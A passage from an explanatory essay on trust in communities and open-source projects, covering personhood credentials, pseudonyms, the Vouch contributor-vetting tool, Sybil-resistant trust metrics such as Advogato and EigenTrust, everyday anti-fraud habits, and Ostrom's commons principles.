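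| Signed content record | Shows how someone made a file | Exposes some fakes | No | Only if people can identify the signer |
| Watermark or AI label | Shows that someone used AI | Exposes some fakes | No | No |

Only the personhood credential with a lasting pseudonym supports all four, and even then somebody has to notice the misconduct and describe it truthfully. Signed delegation works best when tied to such a pseudonym, because otherwise Ben could delegate to his assistant under a new name every week.

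### The same person as last week

Anna can recognise Ben in the street's online group by his ordinary account, without a worldwide credential. Because he logs in with the same name and password, he is probably the person who returned her drill last week. A personhood credential is useful mainly when Ben wants to avoid recognition, because it stops him from coming back as someone else.

For that purpose, a credential only has to be unique within the group. Adler and colleagues' definition allows local issuers, so a library could give one to each adult who shows proof of living nearby. This would exclude fewer residents than a system that requires an Orb, and someone on another continent would have no local credential to sell. But the library would need to catch anyone who came back for a second one.

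Members need each other's legal names only when someone could gain more by cheating than their membership is worth to them. A pseudonym is enough for lending a drill, but someone lending $5,000 should know the borrower's legal name in case they need to sue.

Pseudonyms that differ between communities protect people who need privacy. A member of a support group for people with AIDS can build a good reputation there without anyone outside the group finding out that they belong to it. But the same protection helps a cheat start again in another community. The woman who deceived one support group after another could have done so even with a perfect personhood credential, because each group would have seen a name with no history.

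Communities could choose whether to share pseudonyms. The formula gives a person the same pseudonym in any groups that enter the same text for "community". If all the tool-lending groups in a town entered "town tools", a ban from one could apply to Ben in the others, but not in his support group. The diamond exchanges did something similar when they posted a cheat's name in every clubroom. Members should know about the arrangement before they join, since it also lets these groups share information about honest people.

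Lasting pseudonyms also have to survive the loss of a phone. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes a change from credentials tied to one device to accounts that people can recover and use on several devices. To preserve reputations, recovery has to restore the same secret number, and so the same pseudonyms. Otherwise, honest members who lost their phones would also lose years of good standing, and cheats could escape a bad record by losing a phone on purpose.

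An honest newcomer might want to bring a good reputation from another community. In principle, someone could prove that the same secret number produced two of their pseudonyms, without revealing the number. But voluntary proof can become hard to refuse. Adler and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI agents, as people begin to suspect unverified agents once trustworthy principals verify theirs. If newcomers to the street routinely linked their old pseudonyms, a person whose only other pseudonym was in a support group would have to choose between revealing it and looking dishonest.

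## Vouching and other rules a community can run itself

A newcomer who would rather not reveal an old pseudonym can instead ask an existing member to vouch for her. The member then risks their own reputation on how she behaves. If Carla vouches for her colleague Elena, and Elena doesn't return Anna's drill, the neighbours think less of both women. This requires no central authority because the neighbours already know Carla.

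Vouching also gives the neighbors information they couldn't get otherwise. Carla has seen how Elena treats borrowed things at work, which is hard to fake with software, unlike a competent first patch.

### What the voucher stands to lose

Suppose Carla gains v if Elena joins, loses L if Elena turns out to be a cheat, and thinks the chance of that is p. She will vouch when v > pL, or

p < v/L.

If the loss is five times the gain, Carla vouches only for people she considers less than 20 percent likely to cheat. If it is twenty times the gain, her limit is 5 percent. With no penalty, she might as well vouch for anyone who asks. If the penalty is very large, she would vouch for nobody, so honest strangers couldn't get in.

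The penalty doesn't deter the two women if they are working together and Elena can take more than their combined standing is worth to them. So a vouch should be enough to let Elena borrow a drill, but not to let her manage the street's repair fund.

### How Vouch works

The best-known recent attempt to turn vouching into software is Vouch, which Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, released for open-source projects in February 2026. Contributing used to take enough effort to keep careless people away, and Hashimoto wanted a replacement for that barrier. In the launch post, Hashimoto credits the idea to an existing system in a project called Pi.

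Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026) reproduces the documentation. A project that uses Vouch on GitHub can set it up as follows:

1. The project keeps a text file of account names. A plain name means that someone has vouched for the account, and a minus sign means that someone has denounced it.
2. When an outsider opens a pull request, the software looks up their name. It lets bots and collaborators with write access through automatically.
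3. If nobody has vouched for the outsider, the software can close the pull request. A project can also choose a milder setting that blocks only denounced accounts.
4. A collaborator with a sufficiently senior role can comment "vouch" or "denounce" under an issue, which is a thread for reporting a problem. The software then updates the file.
5. The project can also read other projects' files and accept their decisions.

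Hashimoto lets each project decide who deserves a vouch and what a vouched person may do. Vouch's file has no separate field for who vouched, although a project can add a note. Vouch also has no built-in penalty for a member who vouches for a cheat, so a project that wants members to risk their own standing when they vouch has to add that rule itself.

Maintainers can still review and reject code from people on the list, so a bad vouch usually just wastes some of their time. This review matters because the xz attack came from an account that people already trusted. Chiang argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026) that projects mainly lack reviewers and careful control over who may change the code. Vouch can save reviewers time, but they can't use it to detect whether a trusted colleague has become dangerous.

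Eleven days after its creation, Vouch had 3,024 stars on GitHub, and people had made 45 copies to modify. Stars show interest rather than use. Later that month, mitchellh wrote that more projects were adopting it and reporting good results, but gave no figures. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of the AI rules of 67 open-source projects, describes Vouch as an early sign that projects are moving from written rules to software controls. The study didn't measure whether any of the rules worked.

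### Why counting endorsements fails

In Vouch, people on the list can't add others unless the project gives them that power. Many communities would like members to be able to add others, because a few founders can't know everyone. But as Douceur pointed out, a few dishonest members can then admit any number of invented ones.

Requiring several endorsements only delays this. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, calculates how many mistaken endorsements an attacker needs from real members. If the street requires three endorsements per newcomer, Ben can get three invented accounts admitted with nine endorsements from real members, three for each account. Those three accounts can then admit as many others as he likes. If the street requires ten, he needs 100 from real members, but every honest newcomer also has to find ten people willing to vouch.

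The alternative is to limit how much trust can pass from one person to another. Imagine that Ben has 1,000 invented accounts and that Carla, the only real member he has fooled, gives one of them 2 units of trust. If the street counts endorsements, all his accounts can endorse the one he uses to borrow tools, which then has 1,000 endorsements. If the street limits trust, his accounts can pass Carla's 2 units around, but they can't add to them:

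trust that reaches Ben's accounts ≤ total limits on links from real members = 2.

If Ben also persuades Dave to extend 3 units, the total becomes 5. He can now gain only by fooling real people, not by inventing more accounts. AI may still help him fool them, as the secret experiment on Reddit suggests.

Douceur concluded that a group without a central authority can't reliably keep invented members out, but Levien's answer is that it can limit how many get in. He tested this on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that he opened in November 1999. A few hand-picked founders had a limited number of places to give out, and each person who joined used one of the places they received and could pass on the rest. In Levien's illustration, a member with nine places keeps one and passes on eight, while a member further from the founders has three and passes on two. If Carla were the member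 with three places, Ben could get at most two accounts in through her.

After about 18 months, Advogato had over 1,000 active members and very little spam or trolling. Levien calls this strong anecdotal evidence, which seems fair. Nobody ran the same site without the limits for comparison, and a website for programmers in 2001 may not have attracted many determined attackers.

### EigenTrust, EigenKarma and AgentValve

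Three later systems also pass trust from person to person, and they limit it in different ways.

EigenTrust dates from 2003 and was a way to find reliable partners in file-sharing networks. As the blogger rekmarks explains, each participant has a trust budget of 1 to divide among the participants they know. A participant's score depends on the shares they receive and on the scores of those who gave them:

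score of i = (1 − a) × Σ(share that j gives i × score of j) + a × (starting share of i).

The starting shares go to a few participants whom everyone assumes to be honest, and a is the weight that these shares get.

Suppose honest members give Ben's accounts a fraction ε of their trust, after weighting each member by their score, and his accounts give nothing back. The accounts' combined score is then

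(1 − a)ε/(a + (1 − a)ε).

If ε is 1 percent and a is 0.15 (the value used in PageRank, Google's similar method), Ben's accounts get 5.4 percent of the total, whether he has two or a thousand. So EigenTrust limits what fake accounts can gain, but only if its starting members are honest.

The limit disappears if everyone gets the same starting share. With 1,000 honest accounts and 9,000 invented ones, Ben would get more than 90 percent of the total score. Levien makes the same criticism of PageRank when every web page starts with an equal share. Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out symmetric methods of this kind. Choosing particular starting members avoids the problem because the method is then no longer symmetric.

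Limiting Ben's total score may not be enough. If he puts his 5.4 percent into two accounts that trust only each other, and there are 1,000 honest members, each of the two scores more than 25 times the honest average. Anna also can't tell from the scores how much she can safely lend. Rekmarks considers EigenTrust suitable for file sharing because that involves one thing people can measure. But a neighbour who is careful with borrowed ladders might still be very bad with money.

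EigenKarma adapted EigenTrust to online discussion. Each user sees scores based on their own upvotes, then on the upvotes of the people they upvoted, and so on. A million votes from strangers make no difference to a user named Anna if nobody in her network trusts them. EigenKarma should therefore have the same kind of limit as EigenTrust, with Anna as the starting member. But an upvote is a poor sign of trust, since Anna might upvote a joke by someone whose judgement she considers terrible. The design also had a privacy problem, because a new user could upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. A few communities tried EigenKarma before its developers largely abandoned it.

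AgentValve limits trust to a set amount of money, so invented identities can't raise the amount at risk. Zhang and colleagues found that 10,000 invented identities raised that amount 10,000-fold under a system that simply counted positive ratings.

Each payment in AgentValve temporarily uses up some of the trust along its path. If the buyer is satisfied, that trust becomes available again, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount of the payment. If the buyer complains, the trust is permanently lost. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the trust becomes available again, so a swindler whose fraud goes unnoticed can steal the same amount twice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee limits the risk at any one moment, but not the total loss over time.

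| Method | Can fake accounts increase the attacker's total? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting endorsements | Yes, without limit | One early mistake can admit everyone |
| EigenTrust with honest starting members | No | A fixed share can still produce a very high score |
| EigenTrust with equal starting shares | Yes | Whoever has the most accounts wins |
| EigenKarma | No, if it divides trust as EigenTrust does | People upvote for reasons other than trust |
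| AgentValve | No | Undetected fraud can happen again |

Levien suspects, without proof, that every method that resists such attacks has what he calls the bottleneck property. In the example, this means that adding accounts on Ben's side of Carla's link doesn't change how much trust the link gives him.

### Checks that need no software

A street of 31 people doesn't need to calculate anyone's score. A few habits can protect it from most of the same attacks.

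The first is to meet newcomers in person. Ben can invent twenty neighbours online, but he would have to hire twenty people to play them at a barbecue. Ford and Strauss suggested a more formal version in which people gather in several places at the same time, and everyone who attends gets one pseudonym. Because nobody can attend two gatherings at once, this limits each person to one pseudonym without anyone having to show a passport. But meetings exclude people who are ill or live far away, and members of a support group may not want to show their faces.

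Calling back protects Anna against a clone of Carla's voice only if she uses a number she already has, because a number the caller gives her could lead back to the impostor. If one in a hundred calls asking for money is fake and the average loss would be $500, each call back saves $5 on average and takes about two minutes, so it makes sense for requests for money but not for every casual call.

A code word works even when the real Carla can't answer her phone. Families should agree on it in person and keep it out of messages, where a thief or an AI assistant with access to the account could find it. They also need to replace it once someone has used it on a suspicious call. People forget code words, especially when they're frightened, so if a caller can't give it, it's best to treat that as a reason to call back rather than as proof of fraud.

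Probation limits the damage newcomers can do before anyone knows them, and it is one form of the dues that many groups require of them. The software project Jaeger, for example, limits how many pull requests new contributors can have open at once, and Yang and colleagues report that the project may put any others on hold or close them. A limit on each account doesn't stop someone with a thousand accounts, but if each member could sponsor only two newcomers at a time, those accounts would need 500 sponsors.

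Communities should also know who is responsible for each agent they admit. The database project CloudNativePG holds the human contributor solely responsible and never accepts "The AI generated it" as an excuse. On the tool-lending street, neighbors could require every agent to borrow under its owner's name, with its loans counting toward the owner's limit. Ben could then run a thousand agents and still borrow no more than before. If an owner moved away or stopped answering messages, the agent would lose access too.

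Vouch doesn't enforce this rule, because it automatically lets bots through. An agent with an ordinary user account would still need a vouch, but the person giving it might not know who runs the agent.

### Cliques and outsiders

People mostly vouch for people they know, so vouching favours friends of existing members over equally honest strangers. The Maghribi traders passed up profitable agents for much the same reason. In a software project, a talented student in a country where nobody knows the maintainers may never get a chance to contribute.

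Limits on trust can also shut out people who are connected. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried to send modest payments between pairs who were linked through others. In 44 percent of cases, no combination of paths had enough trust for the payment. The problem almost disappeared in simulated networks where each participant trusted six others and a payment could use at least two sufficiently long paths. Such limits would therefore shut out fewer people on a street where everyone knows several neighbours than in a new market full of strangers.

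Vouching is still less restrictive than refusing all outside contributions, as some of the projects that MacManus describes do. Strangers can earn a vouch by writing a helpful problem report, if a maintainer replies "vouch". But Vouch can now close those reports automatically too, and a project that closes both code and problem reports from strangers leaves them no obvious way to introduce themselves. Strangers who don't write code would also lose what Chiang considers their main way to contribute.

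One remedy would be for maintainers to review two randomly chosen patches a week from people without a vouch. This would take them the same time however many patches arrived. A stranger's patch would have a one in ten chance of review if 20 arrived that week, but only one in a hundred if AI raised the number to 200. The lottery would keep the project open in principle, but it would be a slow way in for any particular stranger.

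### Denunciation and shared lists

Vouch lets an authorised collaborator denounce someone with a single comment, without giving a reason. This is useful when an account has just submitted fifty useless patches, but it also lets a maintainer who has lost an argument denounce the other person. The denunciation may look more reliable than ordinary gossip because it appears on an official list.

A project can reduce this risk by requiring evidence, a second maintainer's agreement and an expiry date. It can also make false complaints expensive. In AgentValve, a malicious buyer has to spend money with honest sellers before complaining can do much damage. If payments can pass through at most six links, each $10 spent this way can destroy up to $50 of trust between honest agents. That is still a lot, but the buyer's spending limits the damage, whereas a slanderer with free accounts can post unlimited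 complaints.

Shared lists spread mistakes as well as warnings. Hashimoto hopes that projects with similar values will share their lists automatically, so that a decision in one has "ripple effects" in others. Suppose each project has a 1 percent chance of wrongly denouncing a particular honest contributor, and every project blocks anyone whom another has denounced:

| Projects sharing lists | Chance of a wrongful ban everywhere | Chance if two projects must agree |
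|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The calculation assumes that projects make mistakes independently. If they copy each other's denunciations, two lists may contain only one person's opinion, and requiring the lists to agree helps much less. Similarly, if each of 100 projects independently has a 1 percent chance of vouching for a particular cheat, and all of them accept each other's vouches, the cheat has a 63 percent chance of getting in everywhere.

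Sharing lists therefore brings back the problems of a large group, because a maintainer knows the people on their own project's list but not the thousands on everyone else's. In *Show HN*, rosslazer presented Vouchbook, which searches GitHub for these lists and combines them into one score for each person. The planned next step was to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. Vouches from projects with more stars count for more, but anyone can start a project and fill its list with invented accounts, so the score's reliability would depend on how hard it is to fake stars.

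It is safer to treat other projects' denunciation lists as a reason to look more closely. The diamond exchanges Dixit describes shared a trader's name only after an arbitrator had heard the case and the trader had refused to pay. Open-source projects could share denunciations on similar terms, with a link to the evidence, and still decide for themselves.

### Ostrom's principles

Other groups have worked out similar rules without software. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a limited resource, such as a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and identified eight principles typical of the lasting ones. The limited resource in an open-source project is the maintainers' time, and on the tool-lending street it is the neighbours' willingness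 to lend to people they don't know well.

| Ostrom's principle | Tool-lending street | Vouch |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | A list of members and the owners of all agents | Yes, the project's list |
| Rules suit local conditions | A deposit for the chainsaw but not for the ladder | Yes, each project sets its own |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Borrowers and lenders both vote | Only if the project allows it |
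| Monitors are members or answer to them | Lenders report what came back | Mostly, since maintainers review the work |
| Penalties start small | A reminder, then a deposit, then a ban | Partly, since a maintainer can withdraw a vouch before denouncing someone |
| Members can settle disputes cheaply | A neighbour hears both sides | Only if the project arranges it |
| Outside authorities let the group govern itself | The lending website accepts the street's rules | Depends on the company hosting the project |
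| Small groups form part of larger ones | Streets share the names of proven cheats | Yes, through shared lists |

Vouch works best for setting boundaries and worst for handling disputes. A contributor who thinks a denunciation was unfair needs someone to appeal to, preferably not the person who made it. Small penalties also matter, because a first offence may be a misunderstanding, especially if an agent committed it, and a ban is a heavy penalty for configuring an assistant badly.

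The principle about outside authorities is easy to overlook online, where a company often controls a community's meeting place. In April, Hashimoto (2026) announced in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* that the first project to use Vouch would move elsewhere. The project can take its Vouch file with it because the format isn't tied to GitHub. But each name in the file belongs to an account on a particular site, so contributors who open new accounts will have to show that they are the same people.

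Ostrom found these principles by studying groups that had already survived, so adopting them doesn't guarantee that a new group will last. Her groups also had an advantage that many online communities lack, in that a member could not return under several new identities. If a farmer took too much water from the canal, his neighbours knew who he was and where his fields were.
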